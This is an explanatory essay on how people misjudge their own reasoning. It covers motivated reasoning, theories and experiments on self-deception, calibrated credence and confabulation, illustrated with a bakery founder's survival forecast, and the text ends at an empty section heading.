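# How well people judge their own reasoning: self-deception, motivated reasoning and how firmly to hold a conclusion

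## What it means to misjudge one's own reasoning

Psychology and philosophy both study how well people can judge their own reasoning. Psychologists run experiments on how people reach conclusions and how well they can explain afterwards what moved them. Philosophers ask what a person should believe once she learns that her own reasoning may be unreliable. Both start from the ordinary observation that people often reach the conclusion they were hoping for while feeling that they are only following the evidence.

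### A founder's estimate

Suppose a woman who opened a bakery a year ago asks herself whether it will still be in business in four years. She thinks it over and decides that it almost certainly will.

The general record is less encouraging. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 79.6% of private business establishments that opened in March 2013 were operating after one year, 50.6% after five and 34.7% after ten. The five-year survival rate was 51.6% for businesses that opened in the year to March 2019 (Axios, 2025). The bakery has already survived its first year, so it is fairer to compare it with other firms that did the same. In the 2013 group, about 64% of those firms (50.6 out of every 79.6) reached year five. She may have good grounds for an estimate above 64%, but most founders seem to think they have such grounds.

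Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, typically about a year earlier. On average, the owners put their own business's chances of success at 8.1 in 10, and a third of them chose 10 in 10. They gave "any business like yours" an average of 5.9. Owners with little preparation were about as optimistic as owners with a lot. If these owners were a fair sample of businesses like theirs, the two averages can't both be right. This gap is better evidence of misjudgment than a gap between the owners' estimates and survival statistics, because the survey didn't define success and many survival studies count a firm as gone when its owner sells it.

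Founders can overestimate their chances of success simply by reasoning badly. Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007) found in *What competition?* that people deciding whether to enter a market looked mainly at their own competence and relatively little at their competitors' strength. Wishful thinking isn't needed to explain this. The same neglect appeared among professionals who had considered starting a firm but decided against it, some because they thought they weren't good enough.

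She may also reason toward the answer she wants. The median owner in the 1985 survey worked at least sixty hours a week on the business, and two thirds had invested $10,000 or more. Cooper and colleagues connect the owners' optimism with "post-decisional bolstering", the tendency to exaggerate the attractions of an option after choosing it. The bakery owner may then treat a good month as a trend but blame a bad one on the weather.

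Whichever of these has happened, she may not know it. If a friend asks why she is so sure, she will mention her regulars, the location and the wedding orders, all of which are real. This mistake about her own thinking does separate harm, because a founder who believes she has weighed everything impartially sees no reason to lower her estimate to correct for optimism.

An observer has trouble telling bad reasoning from wishful reasoning, because people mostly want their existing beliefs to be true. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) call this the observational equivalence problem in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*. A person who dismisses an unwelcome report may be protecting a wish, or may just find the report implausible given her other beliefs. The 1985 survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

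### Motivated reasoning and self-deception

Motivated reasoning is reasoning that depends on which conclusion the reasoner wants, as well as on the evidence. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) counted as a motive any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning, including both the wish to be right whatever the answer (an accuracy goal) and the wish for one particular answer (a directional goal). Hutmacher and colleagues note that most researchers now use the term only for cases in which a directional goal dominates, such as the bakery.

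On Kunda's account, people come to believe what they want to only if they can put together a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. So the founder searches her memory for one, and she remembers the regulars before she remembers the empty shop in January. Her memories are true, but she doesn't notice that she has drawn on only part of what she knows, or that with a different wish she might have justified the opposite conclusion. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she takes from earlier researchers. The need for a justification also limits what people can believe, since no selection of memories will justify the founder's conclusion once the landlord changes the locks.

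Self-deception is forming or keeping a belief against one's evidence because of a motive one does not acknowledge. Motivated reasoning doesn't always lead to self-deception. The founder may have leaned toward a cheerful answer about her bakery and still reached one that her evidence supports, if the books are healthy. But she is deceiving herself if the books show a year of losses and she has found a separate excuse for each.

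Philosophers disagree about nearly every part of the concept of self-deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) includes in its minimal description that the belief is false. The definition above leaves that out, because a founder who ignores dire accounts and is then saved by a lucky contract misled herself just as much as one whose company failed. Otherwise it stays close to the account of the philosopher Alfred Mele, who held that a person deceives herself if her belief is false, a motive biases how she treats her data, this biased treatment produces the belief, and the data she has favor the opposite. Mele later added conditions to meet critics. His account doesn't require her to plan to lie to herself, an idea that leads to well-known paradoxes. Wishful thinking is similar, but on one common view the wishful thinker has less contrary evidence, or none.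 On this view, a founder who is certain of success on opening day, with no accounts yet to look at, is thinking wishfully. If she is just as certain after a year of losses, she is deceiving herself.

### What introspection can reach

Introspection is direct first-person awareness of one's own mental states and processes, as opposed to inferring them from behavior. When the founder opens a letter from the bank and feels dread, she knows of the dread by introspection. When she notices that three such letters have sat unopened for weeks and concludes that she must be frightened, she is inferring her fear from her behavior, just as her sister could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), most philosophers accept that introspection yields judgments only about one's own mind, and only about what is going on in it now or was a moment ago. Many would add that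 the judgment must be fairly direct.

The founder can be fairly sure that she believes the bakery will survive, but she may not know whether hope caused that belief. Even the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose 1977 paper did much to discredit introspection, allowed that people know their attitudes and current sensations with near certainty. They questioned people's knowledge of mental causes and processes.

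People also seem to notice this sort of blindness more readily in others. According to Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, they describe other people as conformist but explain the same behavior in themselves by citing reasons. People do show some skill at monitoring simple mental operations, such as where their attention is, but Sackur leaves open whether this ability and the broader kind of self-knowledge belong together. Success at the simple tasks is therefore weak evidence that people can spot their own motives.

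### Credence, calibration and Bayesian updating

The founder's claim that "it will survive" leaves out how sure the founder is, which a credence would express. A credence is a degree of belief, given as a probability from 0 (certain that the claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that philosophers dispute whether plain belief is just a high credence or a separate state of mind. Either way, credences are useful for judging confidence because one can check them over many cases.

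Confidence can be checked for calibration, which is how closely it matches the actual rate of success. If a well-calibrated person gives 80% to a large number of claims, about 80% of them turn out true. The outcome of one bakery can't show whether a credence of 90% was a mistake, since firms with a 90% chance do sometimes close. The owners in the 1985 survey would have been calibrated as a group only if about 81% of them succeeded, including everyone who chose 10 in 10. Good calibration doesn't require much insight, though. Someone who gave every new American firm a 51% chance of reaching its fifth year would be close to perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts wouldn't help a bank decide which firms to lend to.

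Credences should move as evidence comes in, and the norms for how they should move are a main subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. Bayesian updating means changing a credence by the amount that probability theory prescribes for the new evidence. Say the founder starts at 50% and consults an adviser whose verdicts on young firms are right two times in three, both for firms that will survive and for firms that will fail. The adviser's verdict on the bakery is favorable. Now imagine 600 firms like hers, of which 300 will survive. The adviser approves 200 of those 300, and also, wrongly, 100 of the 300 that will fail. Of the 300 firms with a favorable verdict, then, 200 survive, and her new credence should be 67%. As a formula:

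(2/3 × 1/2) ÷ (2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

The calculation is quicker with odds. She starts at 1 to 1. A favorable verdict from such an adviser doubles the odds to 2 to 1, and an unfavorable one halves them. A second favorable verdict, from an independent and equally good adviser, would raise the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

Her wishes might distort this arithmetic by affecting which verdicts she counts. Suppose she consults four such advisers and hears two favorable verdicts and two unfavorable ones. These cancel out, so she should be back at 50%. But she decides that one of the pessimists knows nothing about baking and that the other was in a bad mood, so she counts only the favorable pair and arrives at 80%. She'll find no mistake if she checks her calculation, because the mistake was in choosing what to count, and she had a reason for each choice.

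She can also treat her own conclusion as she would an adviser's and ask how reliable it is. Suppose she starts at 50%, thinks for an evening, and decides that the bakery will survive. If her thinking is right two times in three, she should end at 67%. If her hopes would lead her to this conclusion about 90% of firms that will survive and 60% of firms that will fail, the odds rise only to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. If she would have reached it whether the bakery was going to survive or fail, her conclusion is no evidence about the bakery, and she should stay at 50%.

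### Holding a conclusion loosely

People who worry about misjudging their own reasoning often advise holding conclusions loosely. This can mean being only moderately confident in a conclusion, staying ready to revise it, or limiting how much one risks on it. A person can do any one of these without the others.

A person can be highly confident of something and still change their mind quickly. The founder is 95% sure one morning that a client's payment has arrived, but she checks her account and finds no payment. Suppose the bank's website fails to show one in a hundred of the payments that have arrived. Out of 1,000 mornings when she is 95% sure, the website would show no payment on the 50 when it hadn't arrived and on nine or ten of the 950 when it had. Her confidence should therefore drop to about 16%. Most people would make roughly that change in a few seconds, without feeling that they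 had been dogmatic.

A moderate credence can be immovable. Anyone who knows that a coin is fair will rightly give heads a 50% chance on the next toss, whatever the last ten tosses were. It is harder to justify a founder giving her new prices a 50% chance of working and still saying 50% after a year of sales figures, because those figures are evidence about whether the prices work.

How much a person commits to something can also differ from how likely she thinks it is to succeed. *Conviction without self-deception*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a swimmer on the diving platform who knows she has a 17% chance of winning but still fills herself with confidence. This isn't irrational, since swimming half-heartedly would lower her chance. Similarly, a founder can be 90% sure that her bakery will succeed and still refuse to mortgage the family home for it.

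A second essay from the same forum, *Reflections on the scout mindset*, shows what can happen when someone drops the limit on stakes. (The scout mindset is the aim of seeing things as they are, not as one would like them to be.) Its author would normally have defended a striking argument in conversation without acting on it, but this time adopted the conclusion as a whole worldview, and later called that "a major mistake". The essay recommends more skepticism toward more extreme beliefs, partly because they do more to change how one acts. That reason seems to confuse a belief's consequences with its probability. Large consequences are a reason to check further and to risk less on the belief in the meantime, but they don't make it less likely to be true.

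Cooper and colleagues advised new owners to form ties with board members and professional advisers who can look at the business with some detachment. The advice is about revising one's judgment, and an owner can follow it without feeling less confident. The researchers thought her confidence probably helped sustain the sixty-hour weeks, and they found it hard to judge whether the optimism did harm.

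### An argument for less confidence

The case for holding conclusions more loosely than people naturally do has four steps.

1. Motives bend reasoning, so that people reach the conclusions they want more often than their evidence warrants.
2. The bending is hard to see from inside.
3. A person cannot avoid it by merely entertaining ideas without committing to them.
4. So her confidence should be lower, or she should revise it more easily, than her reasoning by itself would suggest.

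People who write about clear thinking often claim that wishes bend reasoning without the reasoner noticing. *You must not fool yourself*, a forum essay that takes its title from a talk by the physicist Richard Feynman, calls the core mechanism "very well-established" but grants that nobody has settled how prevalent self-deception is. How much people should trust their own conclusions depends on that prevalence. Lowering confidence across the board would do more harm than good if wishes distort one belief in fifty, but a founder should hardly trust her own forecast if they distort most beliefs people hold about themselves and their projects.

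The claim about entertaining ideas answers a defense the founder might offer. She might say that she is only considering the hopeful view and will judge it later, or that she merely accepts it in her business plan, using it as a premise without necessarily believing it. Her defense is sound on the Cartesian view of belief, which holds that people first understand a claim and only then believe it, reject it or suspend judgment. On the Spinozan view, understanding a claim includes believing it, and rejecting it is a later step that takes effort, so she may keep believing an idea she only meant to consider if she is tired or distracted. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats the choice between the two views as unsettled. If the Cartesian view is correct, motives could still distort her reasoning without her noticing, but suspending judgment would give her some protection.

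Even if all of this is true, the conclusion also requires knowing the size and direction of the distortion. A person whose anxiety pushes her toward the worst case should become more confident, and one who has already allowed for her optimism would overcorrect by allowing for it again. Lowering confidence is also a different remedy from revising more easily. Suppose the founder who counts only favorable verdicts starts at 33% confidence instead of 50%. Two favorable verdicts bring her to 67%, and four bring her to 89%. Starting lower helps her very little because she still isn't counting the unfavorable verdicts.

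## Theories of why people deceive themselves

Many philosophers and psychologists have based their theories of self-deception on the way one person deceives another. A swindler knows the truth and deliberately gets a customer to believe something else. According to these theories, a founder who deceives herself into believing that her bakery will survive, even though its books show a year of losses, does the same to herself. This comparison leads to two paradoxes.

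### Two paradoxes

The static paradox is about the founder's state of mind. The swindler believes the claim is false and the customer believes it is true, so someone who plays both parts has to believe p (the bakery will survive) and also believe not-p (it won't). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this isn't strictly impossible. A person can believe p and believe not-p without combining them into the belief that both are true, and most people probably hold some inconsistent beliefs they have never compared. But the founder thinks about her bakery's future every day, and it's hard to see how she could knowingly hold opposite beliefs about it.

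The dynamic paradox is about how she gets into that state. If she deceives herself on purpose, she presumably knows what she is doing, and a trick rarely works on someone who knows about it. To hide the losses from herself, she would have to keep track of what she was hiding.

A few philosophers have concluded that self-deception can't happen. Most intentionalists, who hold that people deceive themselves on purpose, try to avoid the paradoxes by separating the deceiver from the deceived.

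In some theories, a person knows the truth at one time and believes the falsehood at another. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, imagines Ike, a forgetful prankster who writes in his own diary that he was brilliant in class today. Ike knows this is false, but he counts on forgetting that, and weeks later he reads the entry and believes it. There is no paradox, because Ike no longer knows the truth when he comes to believe the lie. Ordinary self-deception is usually much quicker, though. A founder can explain away a bad bank statement while she is still reading it.

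Other intentionalists divide the mind into parts. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the founder resists the conclusion that she will fail partly because she is aware that her evidence favors it, since otherwise she would have no reason to treat the evidence unfairly. The unwelcome thought therefore has to stay in her mind and keep influencing her, and Davidson's account requires only a boundary between that thought and the belief it helps to produce. David Pears went further and gave the deceiving part of the mind its own center of agency, and Amélie Rorty treated that part as a fairly independent agent with beliefs, desires and intentions.

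Theories that divide the mind explain why we feel that self-deceivers are responsible for what they do. But the stronger versions posit divisions that aren't needed to explain anything else about the mind. Even most intentionalists now agree that a good theory should avoid such divisions. Some hope that research on unconscious goals will supply a more ordinary mechanism, but that research is controversial.

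### Mele's answer: biased treatment of evidence is enough

Mele rejects the comparison with the swindler. In one ordinary sense, to deceive people is to cause them to believe something false. Mele once mistakenly told his son that some keys were on the desk, and so deceived him without intending to. People can also deceive themselves without intending to, provided that a wish biases how they treat their evidence. The founder can therefore be self-deceived about the bakery without first believing that it will fail.

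Mele describes several ways people can deceive themselves. A scholar whose paper has been rejected decides that the referees misunderstood a crucial point, and sees only weeks later that they were right. A student in love with a classmate thinks the classmate is playing hard to get, and so takes refusals as signs of interest. People can also turn their attention away from unpleasant facts, or search hard for welcome evidence while missing unwelcome evidence that is easier to find. None of this takes much planning, because people make similar mistakes about matters they don't care about. They remember vivid facts better than dull ones, and they look more for cases that confirm a hypothesis than for cases that refute it. Wanting something to be true can turn these habits in its favor by making the welcome facts more vivid or bringing the welcome hypothesis to mind first.

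The theory that wishes bias reasoning automatically seems to predict too much self-deception, because people want many things to be true without coming to believe them. The scholar with the rejected paper had also hoped, some weeks earlier, that it was ready to submit, but spent another week fixing it. The theory has to explain why that hope didn't bias the scholar's reasoning. José Luis Bermúdez and other intentionalists answer that people deceive themselves only when they intend to.

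Mele replies that it depends on which mistake a person would find worse. The encyclopedia illustrates this with Josh, who loves a certain chocolate and would hate to learn that exploited farmers produce it. Suppose Josh would lose 1 unit of whatever he cares about by wrongly thinking the chocolate clean, and 4 units by wrongly giving it up. If q is the probability that the chocolate is clean, the expected loss from believing it is clean is (1 − q) × 1, and the expected loss from believing it is tainted is q × 4. The first is lower whenever q is above 20%, so Josh needs very little evidence to go on eating. If he worked for a fair-trade group and would lose credibility over a mistake, the losses might be reversed, and he would need q to be above 80%, even though his wish is the same. The same reasoning can explain unwelcome beliefs, such as a jealous husband's conviction that his wife is unfaithful,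 if he dreads being fooled more than being unjust.

The arithmetic works well for deciding what to treat as true, but it is less clear that people then believe it. Josh could keep buying the chocolate at q = 30% while thinking that it's probably tainted, which would be accepting a risk without deceiving himself. The error-cost theory therefore also needs the claim that people come to believe what they treat as true. Bermúdez also objects that people often have the wishes and costs the theory requires and don't deceive themselves. The objection is fair, but intentionalists have a similar problem, since they can't explain why people form the intention to deceive themselves in some cases and not in others.

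Critics also say that Mele's self-deceivers are too comfortable with their beliefs, since real ones show signs of knowing the truth. For example, a student might insist that her grades are fine but never look at them and avoid her teacher. Mele answers that suspecting the truth would explain this behavior as well as secretly believing it would. That seems right if we think of beliefs as having degrees of confidence. A founder who thinks her bakery has a 70% chance of succeeding also sees a 30% chance of losing her savings, which is enough to make her dread a letter from the bank. Mele later added two conditions to his account: that the person consciously sees a significant chance of being wrong, and that she mistakenly thinks her reasoning is sound.

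Some self-deceived people show no suspicion of the truth. *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception* (Lynch, 2017) describes a wealthy man in Ireland whose partner went to prison for conspiring to have him and his two sons murdered. The evidence against her included emails with the hired killer and records of a money transfer. He defended her in court, visited her in prison and spent a large sum on investigators to support her appeal. He staked his money and reputation on her innocence, so it would be odd to insist that he secretly knew she was guilty.

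Perhaps the best objection to Mele comes from W. J. Talbott, in a commentary printed with Mele's article. Talbott finds it hard to believe that blind mechanisms could make people so ingenious at defending a cherished belief and at denying that they hold it only because they want to. Lynch offers a way to accept this without concluding that people intend to deceive themselves. In this account, they intend to find whatever is wrong with the unwelcome evidence. The founder who looks into a pessimistic adviser's credentials does so on purpose, and she may well be right that the adviser knows nothing about baking, but she never looks into the optimists' credentials.

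Gibson (2020), in *Self-deception as omission*, puts the intentional part later. The hopeful belief arises through quick, automatic thinking. The person likes this belief, so she then chooses not to investigate. This fits the founder's unopened letters better than Lynch's theory does, although Lynch's is a better fit for her excuses. She could easily deceive herself in both ways, and neither would require her to believe that the bakery is doomed.

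### Two experiments offered as proof of double belief

Mele showed that self-deceivers needn't hold two opposite beliefs, but some may. Gur and Sackeim (1979), in *Self-deception*, set out to demonstrate that some do. They required that a person hold two contradictory beliefs at the same time, be unaware of one of them, and have a motive for being unaware of it.

Gur and Sackeim made use of people's dislike of hearing recordings of their own voice. Students listened to recorded voices and said whose they were, while the researchers measured their galvanic skin response, a change in the skin's electrical conductance that accompanies arousal. In the first experiment, with 60 undergraduates, some students misidentified a voice while other measures, such as the skin response, suggested that they had recognized it. Gur and Sackeim concluded that these students believed both that the voice was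 theirs and that it wasn't. In the second experiment, they had another 60 students experience either success or failure before hearing the voices. Students who had just failed were more likely to miss their own voice, and those who had just succeeded were more likely to mistake other people's voices for their own.

Mele doubts that a skin response shows a belief, because the body may react to a familiar sound that the person hasn't recognized even unconsciously. Gibbins and Douglas (1985), in *Voice recognition and self-deception*, found nearly the same mismatch between reports and skin responses when the voice wasn't the listener's own. According to Mele, they used the voices of acquaintances. If so, the response might show only that a voice is familiar, and a student could register their own voice as familiar while wrongly thinking that it belongs to someone else.

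The second experiment is better evidence of a motive, but its result can also be explained without two beliefs. If failure makes people reluctant to say "that's me" and success makes them eager to, they will make both kinds of mistake. In their commentary on Mele, Sackeim and Gur complain that he leaves them no way to test for an unconscious belief because he accepts only people's reports as evidence. That would be a serious fault, but Mele asks only for a sign that accompanies believing "this is my voice" and doesn't also accompany merely finding the voice familiar.

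Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, ran the more famous experiment. Each of 38 undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear it. They then exercised and heard a short lecture on life expectancy, which falsely claimed that there are two types of heart, one of which goes with a longer and healthier life. Half of the students were also falsely told that people with the good heart tolerate cold water better after exercise, and the other half that they tolerate it worse. When the students put their arms back into the water, they bore the cold for longer if they had been told this was the healthy sign, and for less time if they had been told the opposite.

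Holding an arm in cold water can't improve a heart, so the students were only producing a sign of good health. *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), by the psychologist Jeremy Dean, reports that 29 students denied deliberately changing how long they lasted and nine admitted it. About 60% of the deniers believed they had the healthy heart, against about 20% of those who admitted it. We would expect this pattern if the deniers had fooled themselves and the others hadn't. But those percentages represent roughly 17 of 29 students and 2 of 9, and with so few students, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight. The shift in how long students tolerated the cold is a much firmer result than this difference.

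Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the students who denied trying to change their pain tolerance believed the denial but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had tried. Mele agrees that they tried and that most of them denied it sincerely, but he sees no need to assume the unconscious belief. The students wanted a healthy heart and thought that a change in tolerance would be a sign of one. This could have moved them to last longer without their believing, at any level, that they were trying to. Similarly, a woman may enroll in law school because she wants her parents' love, while believing that she simply wants to be a lawyer. The students could also explain the change innocently, because most people think they can't control their pain thresholds.

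Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, reply that a wish alone can't do all of this. Whatever lengthens the student's time in the water has to register the difference between how long she would naturally last and how long she is lasting now, so some part of her has information about both. This is a good reason to think that the mind sometimes manufactures evidence as well as interpreting it in a biased way. But registering a difference isn't the same as believing something about it, just as people adjust their balance without having beliefs about the angle of their ankles.

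Their own theory treats the student's behavior as a trade-off:

total utility = outcome utility + λ × (value of self-image after the act − value of self-image before it)

The outcome utility of another second in the water is negative, because it hurts. But staying in also lets the student draw a more favorable conclusion about her heart, and λ is the weight she gives to such news. She stays in until the extra pain outweighs the extra reassurance. If she realized she was staying in for reassurance, the extra seconds should stop reassuring her. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec allow that people sometimes carry on anyway, without getting the comfort.

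A later experiment suggests how the students could have stayed unaware. In *Effort denial in self-deception*, Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014) led women to think that pain tolerance was a sign of how good their skin would be in future. The women's tolerance shifted toward the good sign, but they rated their own effort as if it had shifted the other way. The researchers think that people are unsure how much of their behavior they choose, and that they settle the question in whichever way suits them. On this theory, a person can be, say, 70% confident that her body caused the change and 30% confident that she did, which is ordinary uncertainty and involves no hidden second belief. Neither of the two classic experiments shows that anyone believes both p and not-p, although the cold-water experiment is good evidence that people mislead themselves about why they act.

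### How far a wish can carry a belief

If wishes can bias how people treat evidence, something must also stop people from believing whatever they like. Kunda argues that they need a justification that looks reasonable. A wish therefore has to act through ordinary reasoning, for example by affecting which memories a person recalls, which rules she applies and how strictly she judges evidence.

Kunda tested this in 1987 by having 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of fibrocystic disease, a breast condition that the article linked to cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the claim less convincing than women who consumed little, but men showed no such difference. When the article described the danger as fairly mild, the difference among women disappeared too. Heavy coffee drinkers who feel well have some reason to doubt that coffee is dangerous,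 and more reason to doubt a grave danger than a mild one, so the study doesn't completely separate the effect of wishes from that of prior knowledge. Still, the pattern is what Kunda's theory predicts, and the threatened women were only less convinced by the article and didn't dismiss it.

People's memories also limit what they can convince themselves of. In another experiment that Kunda reviewed, students who had heard that introversion leads to success searched their memories for times when they had been introverted. Most had thought of themselves as outgoing, and they came to see themselves as somewhat less outgoing but not as introverts, presumably because they also remembered many times when they had been outgoing.

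Wanting a particular conclusion can also change which rules people apply, sometimes for the better. Gibson describes a study that used a well-known puzzle, in which a witness reports that a green cab was involved in a hit-and-run. Suppose the witness is right 80% of the time and 15% of the city's cabs are green (the base rate). Of every 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 green ones green and wrongly call 17 of the other 85 green. The chance that the cab was green is therefore 12 in 29, or about 41%. Most people ignore the base rate and give a much higher figure, but people who answered as if they were the green cab company's lawyer used it more reliably. They had a reason to look for considerations that favored the company, and the base rate was a valid one. So a person's wish for a conclusion isn't by itself a sign that the conclusion is wrong.

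The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez proposed a simpler mechanism in 1992. People take welcome information at face value and think harder about unwelcome information. Ditto and Lopez pointed out that on Kunda's account, a person would seemingly have to know which rule gives the desired answer before choosing it. Gibson replies that people could select the rule without knowing it, and that each mechanism may operate in different cases. The simpler mechanism explains the limit. Someone who thinks harder about bad news will find more of its flaws, but if the evidence is strong she will still come to believe it, though later than she should have.

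On either theory, wishes should influence beliefs most when the evidence is vague. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, told people that speed was a sign of either high or low intelligence, then had them track a dot as fast as they could. Across four experiments, people deceived themselves when the feedback was vague but not when it gave exact values. This is a reason for the founder to write down a sales target with a number and a date, such as "forty loaves a day by March", since she could far more easily deceive herself about whether "business is picking up".

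### What self-deception might be for

Knowing how a wish biases belief doesn't explain why people's minds allow it. False beliefs about the world usually do harm, so one might expect evolution or experience to eliminate this bias. It could just be a side effect of otherwise useful shortcuts, but several theorists have argued that it has benefits of its own.

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. Liars give themselves away with shifty eyes, sweaty palms and a croaky voice, but a person who believes what she says has no lie to hide. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, added that sincere falsehoods take less mental effort than lies, and that people punish honest mistakes less severely. So a founder who believes in her bakery should find it easier to get a loan. Trivers had adopted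 Gur and Sackeim's definition, in which a self-deceiver holds two opposite beliefs, but Mele points out that Trivers's theory works better without it. An unconscious belief in the truth would not help the founder persuade the bank, and might make her visibly nervous.

The theory's distinctive prediction is that people's beliefs should move toward whatever they would benefit from having others believe, even when that belief is unpleasant. For example, someone who needs sympathy should come to think that her situation is worse than it is. Studies in which people argue an assigned side have tested part of the theory by checking whether believing their own case makes people more persuasive.

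Paul Christiano makes a related argument in his 2016 blog essay *If we can't lie to others, we will lie to ourselves*. He attributes many apparent biases to a strong desire to look good combined with a limited ability to lie, and he doubts that conscious beliefs are even mostly optimized to track reality. If he's right, people should be most biased in beliefs that others judge them by, such as beliefs about their own motives, fairness or contributions. They should be only mildly biased about matters that don't reflect on them, even if a falsehood about those matters would be profitable. Someone who could lie perfectly should also have less need to deceive herself. Trivers's theory implies this last prediction too, so testing it wouldn't distinguish the two theories.

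In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade others with arguments and evaluate the arguments others offer them. Finding reasons on only one side is a defect in a lone thinker who wants the truth, but it's useful to an advocate because the opponent will supply the reasons on the other side. On this theory, people need only have taken a position to reason toward it, whether or not they want it to be true. For example, someone who has hastily guessed that a film came out in 1994, and doesn't care about the answer, should still find reasons for 1994 if challenged.

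Mercier and Sperber also predict that people will be lax about their own arguments and demanding about other people's, which the other theories give no particular reason to expect. If so, a group whose members disagree but want the right answer should reason much better than its members do alone. Logic puzzles that defeat most individuals do become much easier in groups. The founder may therefore judge her sister's business plan quite well, and could ask her sister to judge hers.

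All three of these theories involve an audience. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole explain why someone might deceive herself with nobody watching. In work beginning with *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), they treat beliefs as having value for the person who holds them. A hopeful belief can be pleasant, and it can also keep a person working when she is tempted to give up. But it leads her into worse decisions. A simplified version of this trade-off is:

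net value of holding credence b = v × b − c × (b − p)²

Here p is the credence that her evidence supports, v is how much she gains from confidence, and c is how much errors harm her. The net value is highest when her credence b is p + v/(2c), as long as this isn't above 1. If the founder's evidence supports 50%, with v = 1 and c = 2.5, her best credence is 70%. If she is about to mortgage the family home and errors would now do four times as much harm, c rises to 10 and her best credence falls to 55%.

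People can't set their credence by a formula, so the theory has to explain how they arrive at the one that suits them. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, they forget bad news. This selective memory makes people overconfident on average only if they underestimate how selective it is. Suppose 40 of 100 founders receive a serious warning in their first year, and half of those 40 forget it. Eighty founders now remember no warning, and 60 of them never had one. If they know how often founders forget, each of the 80 should be 75% confident that she never received a warning. The 20 who forgot are then too confident, but the 60 who had no warning are less confident than they would be if founders never forgot warnings, and the group's average confidence is exactly right.

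The economic theory differs from the others in emphasizing what people lose by being wrong. It predicts that they deceive themselves less when they would lose more, even in private. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec found in an experiment that financial incentives changed how much people deceived themselves about their performance in a contest, although rating themselves highly couldn't improve that performance. Confidence was highest among people who deceived themselves moderately, rather than among those who did so most. But the loss has to fall on the person who holds the false belief. A voter's ballot almost never decides an election, so she loses almost nothing by being wrong about economic policy. The theory therefore predicts more self-deception about politics than about the price of flour.

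A private forecast would help to separate these theories. Suppose the founder privately writes down how many loaves she'll sell next month, and wins a large prize if she's close. Bénabou and Tirole's theory predicts that the prize will make her more accurate. Trivers's and Christiano's theories suggest that secrecy alone should help, since she has nobody to impress. This prediction is less certain, because a habit that evolved for dealing with other people might persist when she's alone, much as people gesture during telephone calls. Mercier and Sperber would expect her to do better if someone who disagreed with her forecast argued with her before she wrote it down.

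## Experiments on explaining one's own choices

A founder who explains why she expects her bakery to survive may be wrong about her own reasons. To test whether people make this kind of mistake, researchers have to compare a person's explanation of a choice with what actually influenced it. The easiest way to know what influenced it is to introduce the influence themselves.

### Influences that people did not mention

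In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passersby in a store which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers look along a row from left to right and put off choosing until late. On their reading, a shopper who praised the knit of her favorite pair was confabulating, or giving a sincere but false explanation of one's own choice or belief.

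In a 1931 experiment, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to tie a weight to one cord, swing it like a pendulum and catch it while holding the other. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and set one cord swinging, as if by accident, and they then typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third credited the hint, even under persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, credited a mental image of monkeys swinging from trees. Maier gave some people a useless hint before the useful one, by twirling a weight on a cord, and all of them said that the useless hint had helped and the swinging cord hadn't.

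People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Cutting the passage made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who read the passage said it had added to the impact.

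These results don't show how often people are wrong about themselves, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong. They admit that they were bad at this, as most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect. Some of the explanations they counted as mistakes may also have been true. In one study, students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, with Tide as the target answer. Across eight such tests, the word pairs raised the share of students giving the target answer from 10% to 20%. Students almost never mentioned the word pairs, and said things like "My mother uses Tide" instead. But about half of the students who gave the target answer would have given it anyway, so their explanations may well have been correct.

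In several older studies that Nisbett and Wilson cite, the main reason to think people were wrong about their own behavior is that they disagreed with the researchers' theory. In 1970, Storms and Nisbett gave insomniacs a fake pill and told them it would make them alert. The researchers expected the insomniacs to blame the pill for their racing thoughts, worry less and so fall asleep sooner. The insomniacs did report falling asleep 28% sooner, but they credited things like having finished an exam and insisted they had forgotten about the pill. Kellogg and Baron repeated the experiment in 1975 and got the reverse result, so the insomniacs may have been right that the pill didn't help them fall asleep.

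### Whether people know more than an observer would

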